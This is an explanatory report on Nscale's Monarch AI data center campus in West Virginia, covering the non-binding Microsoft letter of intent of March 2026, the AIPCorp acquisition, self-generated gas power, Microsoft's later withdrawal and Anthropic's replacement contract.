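# Nscale's Monarch AI campus in West Virginia: the March 2026 letter of intent with Microsoft and the purchase of AIPCorp

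## What did Nscale announce in March 2026, and what became of it?

Nscale is a London company that builds data centers and rents out the AI chips inside them. On 16 March 2026, during chipmaker NVIDIA's GTC conference, it announced two deals involving the Monarch Compute Campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres in Mason County, West Virginia. The first was a letter of intent with Microsoft to provide it with up to 1.35 gigawatts of AI computing at Monarch. A letter of intent records the main terms of a deal the parties mean to negotiate, usually without committing them to complete it. The second deal was an agreement to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), the company behind the campus.

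The plan for Microsoft fell through by the end of the summer. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had withdrawn, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the first of three planned buildings. The campus is under construction and had not begun operating when Meadows (2026) discussed it on 1 December in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*.

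Nscale made its announcements on 16 March 2026, though some copies of its press releases are dated 17 March because of time zones. Aker, a Norwegian investment company with a large stake in Nscale, sent the notice *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) to the Oslo stock exchange at 21:23 on 16 March. The notice refers to Nscale's "announcements today".

The headline of the release announcing the letter (Nscale, 2026) lists Microsoft, NVIDIA and Caterpillar together under the word "Collaboration", but their roles differed. Of the companies in the announcement, Microsoft was the only one that had signed a letter of intent and the only prospective customer for Nscale's computing. NVIDIA, already an investor in Nscale, would sell it next-generation GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in training and running AI models. Caterpillar would sell the gas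 engines to power them. AIPCorp brought the site and the plan for a private power system.

Much of the coverage did not make that distinction. Tech.eu's *Nscale snaps up major US data centre site* reported that Microsoft "will rent" the capacity. In late August, the day after news of the Anthropic contract broke, ITPro's *Reports* (2026) still described Microsoft as Monarch's first customer and did not mention that it had left. Counting both Microsoft and Anthropic as customers greatly overstates the campus's business.

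### Where Nscale came from

Nscale grew out of cryptocurrency mining. Its chief executive, Josh Payne, had worked in coal mines and started a recruitment platform for construction workers in Australia before he moved into energy and crypto. He and Nathan Townsend founded Arkon Energy, an Australian company that ran mining sites in Ohio and Norway. According to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*, Payne announced $110 million of funding for Arkon in December 2023, partly to launch an AI cloud service from its existing data center in Norway. By his count, Arkon began that year with 30 megawatts in operation and ended it with a funded portfolio of 330 megawatts. In February 2024 Arkon tried to list on the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a shell company, but the two sides had given up by November. Nscale split off from Arkon between those dates, and the British company register gives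 its date of incorporation as 29 May 2024.

Moving from bitcoin to AI is a fairly natural step. The Next Web points out in an article on Nscale's business in Portugal that crypto miners already had large electricity supplies and experience running dense computing where power is tight, and that AI came to earn far more per megawatt than bitcoin did. Most of their machines cannot be reused, though, because bitcoin mining chips can do little else.

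Companies like Nscale, whose main business is renting out AI chips and the data centers that house them, are called neoclouds. Wang and Vinn, reporting for Reuters, describe Nscale as owning and operating its own data centers, GPUs and software, much like its American peer CoreWeave. A neocloud generally finds a site with power, builds or leases a data center, fills it with GPUs, often on credit, and earns the money back from customers who rent the machines for years at a time. In February 2026, for instance, Nscale signed a $1.4 billion loan secured by its GPUs.

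A neocloud's biggest customers are often hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Hyperscalers build large data centers of their own, but they also rent from neoclouds because demand for AI computing exceeds what they can build. They have plenty of money and place large orders, but they also have alternatives. In the March release, Jon Tinter of Microsoft described a mix of owned data centers, leased ones and "strategic collaborations".

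Nscale also calls itself a hyperscaler, but "neocloud" is a better fit. In the headline of its release on the AIPCorp purchase, Nscale (2026) promises a "Full Stack AI Hyperscaler". In the same release, Daniel Shapiro, the energy executive who was to run Nscale's new power division, calls the combined company an "integrated neocloud platform".

By March, Microsoft had already signed a contract with Nscale worth up to $14 billion for data centers in Texas, and it was a customer at Narvik in northern Norway. The Narvik relationship has outlasted the Monarch letter. Aker (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that a Microsoft contract for 30,000 GPUs at Narvik had replaced an earlier letter of intent with OpenAI. A few months later, Anthropic took Microsoft's place in West Virginia in a similar way.

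It is unclear how much Nscale had built by March 2026. Its release claims "current capacity of over 1GW". The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) took this to mean capacity in operation and counted Loughton, in Essex, England, among the working sites. But according to The Stack's *Q&A* (2026), a *Guardian* investigation found that same month that Nscale's flagship UK site was still a scaffolding yard. In August, ITPro listed Essex as planned and credited Nscale with one operating data center of its own, in Norway, and several run by partners. The gigawatt can hardly have referred to operating capacity. When Nscale announced Monarch, it had promised much more than it had delivered, which is common among neoclouds and is a reason for caution about every date and figure given for the campus.

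### Measuring computing in gigawatts

The industry measures large amounts of computing by the electric power the machines draw. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and a gigawatt of AI compute is enough chips, servers and networking equipment to draw that much power. This measure is convenient because power is usually what a site runs out of first, and because the number of chips depends on the type used. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* (2026) gives about 104,000 GPUs for Nscale's Texas campus, with an initial size of roughly 240 megawatts, which works out to 2.3 kilowatts of campus power per GPU. Newer chips do more work per watt, however, so a gigawatt of 2027 machines will compute much more than a gigawatt of 2024 machines.

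Anthropic's share of Monarch, about 460 megawatts, equals what some 345,000 American homes draw at any one time, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026). At the same rate, the full 1.35 gigawatts would match about a million homes.

Nscale plans to have 2 gigawatts of generation on the site by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts by 2031. These figures often appear beside the 1.35 gigawatts, but they refer to the power plant's capacity rather than the computers' demand. The plant has to be larger than that demand because cooling also takes electricity, some is lost whenever voltage changes, and a site that makes all its own power needs spare engines for when others are being repaired. Nscale did not say in its March releases how the 650 megawatts beyond the computers' demand divide among these uses.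 The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse, and even Aker did so in its quarterly results, which mention "an LOI with Microsoft, targeting 2GW initially".

### Why the power comes first

For several years, the hardest part of building AI data centers was getting GPUs. Data Center Frontier argues that the bottleneck is now getting everything a data center needs in place at the same time, especially electricity. A developer who wants hundreds of megawatts from the public grid normally has to ask the local utility, which studies whether its network can carry the load and may then need to build lines, substations or power plants. This can take years. Delay is unusually expensive for AI data centers because unused GPUs earn nothing while newer models are already on the way.

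Demand forecasts make the queue for grid connections look worse. Nscale's release cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI data centers could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, more than a hundred times what the Microsoft letter covered. Nscale sells data center capacity and so has an interest in quoting high numbers, but grid connections are scarce whether or not this forecast proves right.

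The Monarch campus would generate its own electricity from natural gas instead of drawing it from the public grid. The generators would sit "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility meter. They would form a microgrid, a local system of generators and users that can run separately from the public grid. Instead of one big power station, Nscale chose Caterpillar's G3500 series of generator sets, each of which combines an engine and an electric generator in one unit. A plant made of many small units can start in stages, so the first building can have power before all the engines are installed. Nscale also says the arrangement protects its neighbors, because a campus that takes no power from the grid does not raise other people's electricity bills. The company has left open the possibility of connecting to the grid later to sell power.

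By generating its own power, the project avoids the wait for a utility connection but still has to wait for Caterpillar equipment, gas pipelines and state air permits. It also has no grid backup, and its on-site power plant produces exhaust.

Still, the events of 2026 lend the idea some support. In April, Data Center Frontier described Microsoft as the anchor tenant that set Monarch apart from speculative projects. Microsoft was gone within months, but the schedule barely changed. Data Centre Review notes that Anthropic's capacity is due in late 2027, about when the first deliveries to Microsoft had been due. A site with a credible plan for electricity could apparently lose its tenant and find another, although the plan will remain unproven until the engines are running.

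### Timeline, January to December 2026

- January: Fidelis New Energy and 8090 Industries launch AIPCorp to develop the Monarch campus, as Marcellus Drilling News' *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026) recounts.
- 9 March: Nscale (2026) announces $2 billion of new funding, with Aker and 8090 Industries in the lead, at a valuation of $14.6 billion.
- 16 March: Nscale announces the letter of intent with Microsoft and the agreement to buy AIPCorp.
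- 4 May: Marcellus Drilling News reports plans for three buildings and 984 gas and diesel engines.
- 8 May: Aker lists the Microsoft letter among the key events of the first quarter. The list looks back to March, so it is weak evidence of how the talks stood in May.
- Summer: Microsoft walks away from the letter. The press reports give no exact date.
- 26 August: Aker announces that Nscale has signed a contract worth about $45 billion at Monarch and does not name the customer. Reuters and other outlets identify it as Anthropic.
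- 18 September: Nscale (2026) announces that it has filed a Form S-1, the document a company registers with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. An account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, by 杨, in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*, includes Anthropic's $45 billion in Nscale's contract total.
- 20 September: Ground work continues at the site and buildings will soon start to go up, the site manager tells Jenkins (2026), in *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*.
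- 25 September: Nscale has raised $3.36 billion ahead of its listing, a little short of the $3.5 billion it wanted, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*.
- 19 October: Reuters reports that Nscale and Anthropic are in talks over a further deal of about $45 billion, according to Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). The report concerns talks, not a signed contract.
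- November: The Sierra Club, an environmental group, places Monarch among the data centers with the greatest potential to pollute in the United States.
- 1 December: Meadows writes that the state's preliminary review has found that the proposed plant, now at 864 gas engines, can meet air-quality requirements. The campus is not yet operating.

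## What did the letter of intent commit Microsoft and Nscale to?

The letter of intent probably committed Microsoft and Nscale to very little. Neither company has published it, so the public has only Nscale's press release and what Aker told the Oslo stock exchange. These describe a plan for a very large deployment, but nothing in them obliges Microsoft to buy any computing.

### What the companies announced

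Nscale's release gives the capacity as 1.35 gigawatts in its headline and first sentence, but as "up to 1.35GW" in a bullet point between them. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so Microsoft could have taken a tenth of the capacity and still have been within the announced terms.

Nscale was to build and run the data centers and deliver the computing in several batches, starting in late 2027. It did not give the size of any batch or a date for the last one. The machines were to be NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems "and future technologies". That wording allowed Nscale to install newer chips, which would probably come out during a rollout lasting several years. Because the hardware could change, the figure of about 430,000 GPUs in Aker's notice could only be an estimate.

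The arrangement was to have two parts, which Nscale described as an "initial multi-year compute services term" and a long-term data center lease.

The companies left out most of what would normally decide whether such a deal is a good one:

- **Price.** Nscale's later agreements with Anthropic are worth up to $44.6 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, for about 460 megawatts. At that rate, 1.35 gigawatts would have come to about $130 billion, though the two deals may have differed in length and in what the price covered.
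- **Length.** "Multi-year" and "long-term" are the only indications.
- **Penalties.** Nscale did not mention what it would owe for late delivery, or what Microsoft would owe for leaving.
- **Conditions.** In March the campus had no finished gas pipeline, and Nscale had not completed its purchase of AIPCorp. AIPCorp itself held only the rights to acquire the land, according to Aker's notice.
- **Expiry.** Letters of intent often lapse on a set date if the parties have not signed a contract by then. Nscale gave no such date.

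Aker had been more specific about an earlier deal. When Microsoft signed up for computing at Narvik in September 2025, Aker (2025) called it a "binding five-year customer agreement" and put its value at about $6.2 billion. Its notice on Monarch did not give a value or a number of years, or use the word "binding".

### How a letter of intent works

A letter of intent comes before a contract and usually states that its terms will not bind anyone until both sides sign one. BeBeez's *Nscale acquires 8GW Monarch Compute Campus* (2026), a reprint of a Data Center Dynamics report, describes such letters as "generally not legally binding", although the report's headline describes Microsoft as "signing on". Nscale's release does not specify whether any part of the Monarch letter was binding.

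Confidentiality and exclusivity clauses in letters of intent are commonly binding. Under an exclusivity clause, one or both parties agree not to negotiate with anyone else for a set period. Courts in some American states, including Delaware and New York, may also enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith, but English courts generally will not. Even where that promise is enforceable, a company can normally walk away if the parties negotiate in good faith but fail to agree.

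The announcement helped Nscale immediately. Rijo reports that the company had confidentially submitted a draft of its Form S-1 on 17 February, a month earlier. Having a customer like Microsoft would help Nscale sell shares and secure engines, permits and loans for the undeveloped site.

The letter gave Microsoft a place in line for Monarch's capacity at little expense. It could also make rivals think the capacity was taken. Amazon, Meta and the neocloud Fluidstack had reportedly looked at Monarch before Nscale bought it, according to *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, a newsletter essay from Measured AI. The essay likens the letter to an option, with Microsoft free to take the capacity or leave it while Nscale carried the cost of building. Nscale was indeed spending the money, but an option is a binding right to buy on agreed terms. If the letter bound neither side, Nscale was also free to look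 for a better customer once any exclusivity period had ended.

A lender can treat such a letter as evidence of demand, start examining the project and negotiate a loan that becomes available once the customer signs a contract. It cannot lend against the customer's payments, because the customer does not yet owe any. With a signed contract, the borrower can usually pledge those payments as security. Aker said cash flow from the Narvik agreement would help fund the project's capital spending. Even a signed contract may not secure financing. Rijo reports that, by Nscale's own account, no one had yet committed financing for the Anthropic agreements.

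### Who would own the chips, the buildings and the power plant

A customer buying compute services pays to use machines that someone else owns and runs, while a customer leasing a data center pays for a building with power and cooling, and often installs its own machines. Nscale did not explain how the two would fit together at Monarch. The word "initial" suggests that Microsoft would have rented Nscale's GPUs for some years and kept the building for longer, with newer machines in it. But the lease could also have been between two companies on Nscale's side, one that owned the building and one that ran the computers.

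On Measured AI's reading, Microsoft would have owned nothing at the campus:

1. Nscale would own the power plant, having bought the engines from Caterpillar, and would use it to supply the buildings.
2. Nscale would build, own and operate the data centers.
3. Nscale would buy the GPUs and recover their cost from Microsoft's payments over several years.

This fits the release, but it is a commentator's interpretation and Nscale has not published terms that would confirm it.

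At other sites, Nscale shares these roles with a landlord. It leases its Texas site from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin mining company, for ten years. The lease is worth about $2 billion to Ionic, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal* (2025), and is "triple-net", meaning Nscale also pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep. At Monarch, Nscale would have been the landlord and the power company as well as the operator of the computers, so it would have kept more of the revenue but had fewer partners to share a loss with.

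The biggest potential loss was on the chips, because most of the money would have gone into them and they lose value fastest. The Information puts the cost of Nvidia-powered servers at upward of $50 billion per gigawatt, so 1.35 gigawatts would need at least $67 billion worth. Measured AI cites a figure of more than $20 billion for the campus and its power plant. Buildings and engines can last for decades with maintenance, but the essay gives GPUs a life of around four years.

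The length of the services term mainly determines who bears that loss. If Microsoft had agreed to a fixed price, it would have kept paying it even after better chips made the old ones cheaper to rent elsewhere. Once the term ended, Nscale would have been left with old GPUs and whatever rent they could still earn.

Nscale did not publish the length of the Monarch term, which is the figure a lender would most want to know. The Narvik agreement shows how much revenue can depend on it. That agreement is worth $6.2 billion over five years for about 52,000 GPUs, or roughly $119,000 per GPU. This works out to about $2.70 per GPU for each hour of the term, including electricity and the building. At the same rate, a three-year term would guarantee Nscale only about $72,000 per GPU, and the rest would depend on the market.

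### Why Microsoft rents as well as builds

In the March release, Jon Tinter, Microsoft's president of business development and ventures, said the company's approach to data centers was "informed by near-term and long-term demand" and combined owned sites, leased sites and collaborations. Building makes most sense for demand that Microsoft expects to last, since it can spread the cost over many years. Leasing helps when customers want computing capacity sooner than Microsoft can build it. In his statement, Tinter did not specify a capacity or date, or promise that Microsoft would buy anything.

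Microsoft had been short of computing capacity for some time. By November 2025 it had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, including about $23 billion to Nscale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). Renting at Monarch would have given Microsoft a large site without using up its own grid connections or construction capacity, according to Measured AI.

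The essay also suggests carbon accounting as a less obvious reason. Because Nscale would run the gas plant and sell computing as a service, Microsoft would count the plant's emissions as supplier emissions, not as its own direct emissions. The lease half of the deal may have removed this benefit. The essay says Microsoft includes data centers that it leases and operates in its own figures, so a long lease on the buildings could have added at least the emissions from their electricity.

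Renting has drawbacks too. The price has to cover the neocloud's profit and its interest payments, and a young company usually pays more to borrow than Microsoft does. The customer also depends on its supplier to finish on time.

### The contracts Microsoft had already signed

Microsoft had firmer agreements with Nscale at four other sites. In October 2025, Nscale announced the Texas and Portugal contracts and the terms for Loughton, England, which built on plans from September (Nscale, 2025). After the Monarch letter, it announced more GPUs for Narvik in April 2026 (Nscale, 2026) and for Sines, Portugal, in May (Nscale, 2026). The GB300 in the table is from the chip generation before Rubin.

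| Announced | Site | GPUs | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 GB300 | in stages from 2026 |
| 15 October 2025 | Texas, about 240 MW | about 104,000 GB300 | from the third quarter of 2026 |
| 15 October 2025 | Sines, Portugal | about 12,600 GB300 | from the first quarter of 2026 |
| 15 October 2025 | Loughton, England, 50 MW | about 23,000 GB300 | from the first quarter of 2027 |
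| 14 April 2026 | Narvik expansion | more than 30,000 Rubin | 2027 |
| 5 May 2026 | Sines expansion | more than 66,000 Rubin | from late 2027 |

These come to roughly 288,000 GPUs. The Monarch letter covered about one and a half times as many. Even without the letter, Rijo's figures imply that Microsoft had signed contracts with Nscale worth up to $43.8 billion, which is the combined total for Microsoft and Anthropic minus Anthropic's share.

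The Narvik expansion contract replaced OpenAI's letter of intent. OpenAI's talks with Nscale had not led to an agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

Even a signed contract does not guarantee that a project will go ahead. Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had pulled out of the English deal (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026). The site could not get enough grid power until the 2030s (Wheatley, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, 2026).

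Nscale has also retracted a public claim about Microsoft's rights. Its October 2025 release originally said that Microsoft held an option on a further 700 megawatts in Texas, starting in late 2027. On 5 November 2026 Nscale added a note calling that statement incorrect, and the release now mentions only the site's potential to grow to 700 megawatts. The next day, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) said that Microsoft had reportedly decided not to use an option to expand there. This conflicts with Nscale's correction, and the public documents do not settle which account is right. If the correction is right, Nscale misstated Microsoft's rights under a signed contract for a year, which is a reason for some caution about its summary of the unpublished letter.

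### The letters Microsoft dropped in 2024 and 2025

Microsoft had withdrawn from data center deals before, on a much larger scale. In February 2025 analysts at TD Cowen, an American brokerage, reported after asking suppliers that it had canceled leases in the US totaling "a couple of hundred megawatts". *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that the analysts also found Microsoft had let agreements for larger sites, totaling over a gigawatt, lapse and had left several deals of about 100 megawatts each. It had stopped converting its preliminary agreements, which usually lead to leases, into leases.

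TD Cowen first suggested that Microsoft might have more capacity coming than it needed, but stressed that this was only its interpretation. A few days later, it gave more weight to OpenAI's shift of some work to other suppliers, such as Oracle. If that was the reason, the demand had moved to those suppliers rather than disappeared. Microsoft declined to comment on the note but said it still planned to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year, though it might "strategically pace or adjust" in some areas.

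By April the reported figure for Microsoft's "lease cancellations" had grown to 2 gigawatts. The research firm SemiAnalysis objected to the term. In *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) wrote that the 2 gigawatts were all non-binding letters of intent, and that Microsoft still had about 5 gigawatts under binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. They argued that Microsoft had been using letters to lock up the market. In mid-2024 it was in talks with almost every data center supplier, then stopped new leasing completely.

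This correction concerned the kind of deal Microsoft had canceled and did not make the retreat any smaller. Patel and colleagues thought Microsoft had dropped well over 2 gigawatts of non-binding deals in two quarters, and they reported that it had also frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction. Their distinction doesn't fully answer TD Cowen, whose February findings included some voided leases. Still, by both accounts, Microsoft had never firmly agreed to take most of the capacity it gave up. For Monarch, Nscale had only a letter of intent, the easiest kind of deal for Microsoft to drop when its plans changed.

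## Why did Microsoft leave, and who took the capacity?

Microsoft left in the summer of 2026, most likely because it was trimming its plans for new data centers. In August, Anthropic took the first building, about a third of the capacity. Nscale described the Anthropic contract in its filings with the US securities regulator. The evidence for Microsoft's exit is much weaker because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

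### How the exit became public

Microsoft's exit became public through coverage of Anthropic's contract. On 26 August, Aker told the Oslo stock exchange that an "undisclosed customer" had contracted for computing at Monarch. Reporters soon identified the customer as Anthropic. According to Data Centre Review, Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft had withdrawn earlier in the summer, which made the capacity available.

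Two days later, the news site Semafor published the fullest account, *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Capelouto that Microsoft had left while reassessing its data centers and its "share of on-site power generation". Microsoft declined to comment.

Those reasons come from one unnamed person, so they are weakly supported. Nscale was preparing to go public at the time, and a source who wanted the offering to succeed would have had a motive to say that Microsoft was reviewing its sites rather than that it had lost faith in Nscale. This motive is only a possibility, because Capelouto does not say which side the person was on. Microsoft's exit is better supported because Bloomberg also reported it, although both outlets may have spoken to the same person.

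Nscale's own figures support Bloomberg's account. On 31 August the company had 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity across all its sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Anthropic's building accounts for about 0.46 gigawatts of that, which leaves 0.91 gigawatts for every other site and customer, too little to include a 1.35-gigawatt Microsoft contract at Monarch.

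Those figures rule out a signed contract but not a surviving letter of intent, since Nscale would not normally count a letter as contracted capacity. Nscale's use of the space is better evidence that the letter is no longer in effect. The campus plan has three buildings, which at 460 megawatts each would hold almost exactly the 1.35 gigawatts the letter covered. Nscale gave the first building to Anthropic and by October was discussing another 460 megawatts with Anthropic. It could not have done that while keeping 1.35 gigawatts for Microsoft.

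### The reported reasons

Companies with as many sites as Microsoft routinely review their portfolios. They compare sites by cost, opening date, location and likely demand, and drop or delay those that rank lowest. A site covered only by a letter of intent is an obvious candidate because leaving it costs little. Monarch could have ranked low without having any particular fault.

The point about on-site power is more specific to Monarch. Capelouto does not explain the phrase, but it presumably refers to the share of Microsoft's computing that would run on electricity generated at the data center instead of from the public grid. Monarch would have raised that share considerably, since gas engines on the site would have supplied all 1.35 gigawatts.

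Microsoft could have had several reasons to limit it. The emissions from a gas plant that serves a single customer are hard to attribute to anyone else. A campus without a grid connection also has no outside supply if its own plant fails, and Nscale had not yet built the plant. Power from a private gas plant may also cost more over time than power from the grid. Capelouto's source did not mention any of these concerns, but each would be an objection to Monarch's design more than to Nscale as a supplier. If the source is right, Monarch's plan to generate its own power, which let it skip the queue for a grid connection, also helped lose its first prospective customer.

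### Google's talks

Google also negotiated for space at Monarch. The talks failed because of an internal review of Google's computing needs and capital spending, the same person told Capelouto. Google did not respond to Semafor's request for comment.

Google was short of computing capacity. On its July earnings call, executives described supply constraints and discussed how to divide scarce capacity among the company's businesses. They gave priority to developing frontier AI, which Google does on its own custom infrastructure, whereas Monarch would have offered NVIDIA machines in another company's building.

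Google's finances were also getting tighter. Its parent company, Alphabet, had raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 and expected to spend more in 2027. Alphabet's infrastructure investment had more than doubled, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative in the latest quarter. Renting from Nscale would have spared Google the upfront cost of the chips but added years of payments to a budget already under review.

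Google did not rule out working with Nscale elsewhere. OpenAI had pulled out of joint projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain in April. *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that Google was planning to take OpenAI's place in Britain.

Capelouto does not say whether Google's talks began before or after Microsoft left. If they overlapped with the letter of intent, either Nscale had not promised Microsoft exclusivity or the promise had expired.

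### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic and Nscale signed four agreements on 25 August, the day before Aker's announcement. Nscale told ITPro that it could not confirm the press reports, but its Form S-1 of 18 September named Anthropic and gave the value of the agreements. Together, the filing and the press reports give these terms:

- **Capacity:** about 460 megawatts, in the first of three planned buildings.
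- **Length:** about six years.
- **Start:** late 2027.
- **Machines:** NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems.
- **Value:** up to about $44.6 billion, which Aker and most news outlets round to $45 billion.
- **Payment:** what Nscale collects depends on delivering the capacity and keeping it available. Under one of the agreements, Anthropic must accept a block of capacity before it owes anything for it, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026).
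- **Termination:** Anthropic may be able to leave if Nscale misses certain milestones or falls short of strict standards for continuous supply, as 李 recounts from Bloomberg's report on the filing.

Bloomberg's summary treats the four agreements as a single deal, so it is unclear whether one missed deadline would let Anthropic end all of them or only the late part. The difference could be worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale, because the first delivery will be on time only if the building, the engines and the chips all arrive in the right order.

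Anthropic has still committed to much more than Microsoft did in March. Nscale includes the agreements in its total for long-term "take-or-pay" contracts, which require customers to pay for reserved capacity even if they don't use it. If Nscale delivers, Anthropic has to pay even if it finds cheaper computing or needs less than it expected.

The price does not suggest that Nscale had to discount the capacity after losing Microsoft. At full value, Anthropic would pay about $7.4 billion a year. Aker's estimate of 430,000 GPUs for the whole 1.35 gigawatts implies roughly 147,000 for Anthropic's share, so each GPU would bring in about $5.80 an hour, compared with the roughly $2.70 Microsoft agreed to pay at Narvik. The comparison is rough because the Monarch figure is a maximum and Rubin GPUs are newer and more powerful than those in the original Narvik contract.

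Anthropic needed the capacity. Earlier in 2026, rising demand had forced it to tighten usage limits on some Claude services, and it said it could raise them again only after arranging to use more than 300 megawatts of computing from SpaceX, Data Centre Review reports. Capelouto values the SpaceX deal at $45 billion and another with the neocloud Fluidstack at $50 billion. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* lists several smaller ones:

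- a $10 billion data center contract with Volta in Norway
- a $9.1 billion, 20-year computing deal with Riot Platforms
- a $5 billion server deal with the chipmaker AMD

With this many suppliers, Anthropic could probably cope with a late opening at Monarch. A delay would hurt Nscale much more, since it has announced no other customer for the campus.

### The talks on a second building

In October, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing another deal. Reuters then confirmed the talks through its own source, according to Slashdot. CNBC's source described a 460-megawatt data center at the same West Virginia site, worth about $45 billion, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic declined to comment. A second deal of that size would bring Anthropic's share to about 920 megawatts, two-thirds of what Microsoft had considered taking.

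The companies do not appear to have signed it. Nscale's active and signed contracts totaled $105.8 billion in an amended filing of 12 November, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). That was only $2.4 billion more than on 31 August, when the total already included Anthropic's first deal. On 4 December, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网, still put Anthropic's business with Nscale at $44.6 billion. The article also warned that Nscale could lose that contract if it ran short of money or fell behind on construction.

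### Loughton and Texas

Monarch was the largest of three Nscale projects that Microsoft turned down or left in 2026.

| Site | Size | What Microsoft had | What it did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch, West Virginia | up to 1,350 MW | letter of intent | walked away in the summer | review of sites and on-site power |
| Texas expansion | 700 MW | an option, by most accounts | declined it months before September | none |
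| Loughton, England | 50 MW | agreement to rent computing | confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October | long delay in grid power |

The Telegraph first reported Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Nscale had aimed to open the site in 2027, and Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer. Adequate grid power was not expected until the 2030s, so Microsoft would have had to wait years for its machines.

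Microsoft said the decision concerned "a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale, BNN Bloomberg reported. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said the issue did not affect its other contracts. Nscale has kept the Loughton project and is looking for another source of power.

Loughton had problems besides the grid. Todorova, writing for the investment firm Leverage Shares, recounts that construction had not started when a *Guardian* journalist visited in March 2026. The 2027 opening was therefore in doubt well before Microsoft withdrew.

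*Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026), a report from Norway, relayed a Financial Times story from early November that Microsoft had turned down an option to more than double an existing contract in Texas. The option was reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. That value is plausible because Microsoft's existing Texas contract is worth up to $14 billion for about 240 megawatts, and at the same rate another 700 megawatts would cost about $41 billion.

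Microsoft decided to pass on the Texas expansion months before Nscale's September filing, according to a Reuters source cited in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). The existing contract stays in place, and Nscale was discussing the unused capacity with several major customers. On 5 November, Nscale withdrew its earlier claim that Microsoft had an option at all. Whether or not the option existed, Microsoft has not taken the extra 700 megawatts.

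Aker's chief executive played down Microsoft's retreat in a response that Tech.eu published on 4 November under the headline *Microsoft 'minor contract' loss, says Nscale key investor*. "Minor" fairly describes Loughton, which accounted for about 8% of the GPUs in Microsoft's announced agreements with Nscale. Monarch and the Texas expansion were not minor, but Microsoft had not signed a contract for the capacity it gave up at either site. The chief executive is also not neutral, because Aker owns a large stake in Nscale.

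### Did Microsoft lose confidence in Nscale?

Microsoft may have made these decisions because it had come to doubt that Nscale could deliver, or because it was dropping some of its sites while demand for computing stayed strong.

The size of the retreat is one reason for doubt. The three projects together came to about 2.1 gigawatts, more than the total capacity Nscale had active or under contract with all customers at the end of August. Microsoft also seems to have stopped signing orders with Nscale in the spring, since the orders described in the September filing date from September 2025 to April 2026.

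Nscale's record gave Microsoft grounds for concern. The company had built little, and in September The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called it a "puny, relatively new entrant" among neoclouds. Construction problems in Britain and Norway later helped delay its IPO to 2027, according to 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). Microsoft is the main customer at Narvik, in Norway.

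But Microsoft also ordered more from Nscale shortly after signing the Monarch letter. The Narvik and Sines expansions, announced in April and May, added more than 96,000 GPUs. A customer that had already decided Nscale could not build data centers is unlikely to have placed those orders. Microsoft's contracts still run to December 2033 and are worth up to $43.8 billion. Microsoft has kept most of them, but this is weaker evidence of confidence because take-or-pay contracts are hard to leave. Its public statement of support is weaker still, because Microsoft gave up nothing by making it.

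The timing fits a review of sites. Microsoft turned down the Texas expansion months before September and left Monarch over the summer, so it may have made both decisions in the same review. The exits became public in a different order, over about ten weeks from late August to early November, which made them look like a customer steadily backing away. Loughton came to light later and had an obvious cause of its own.

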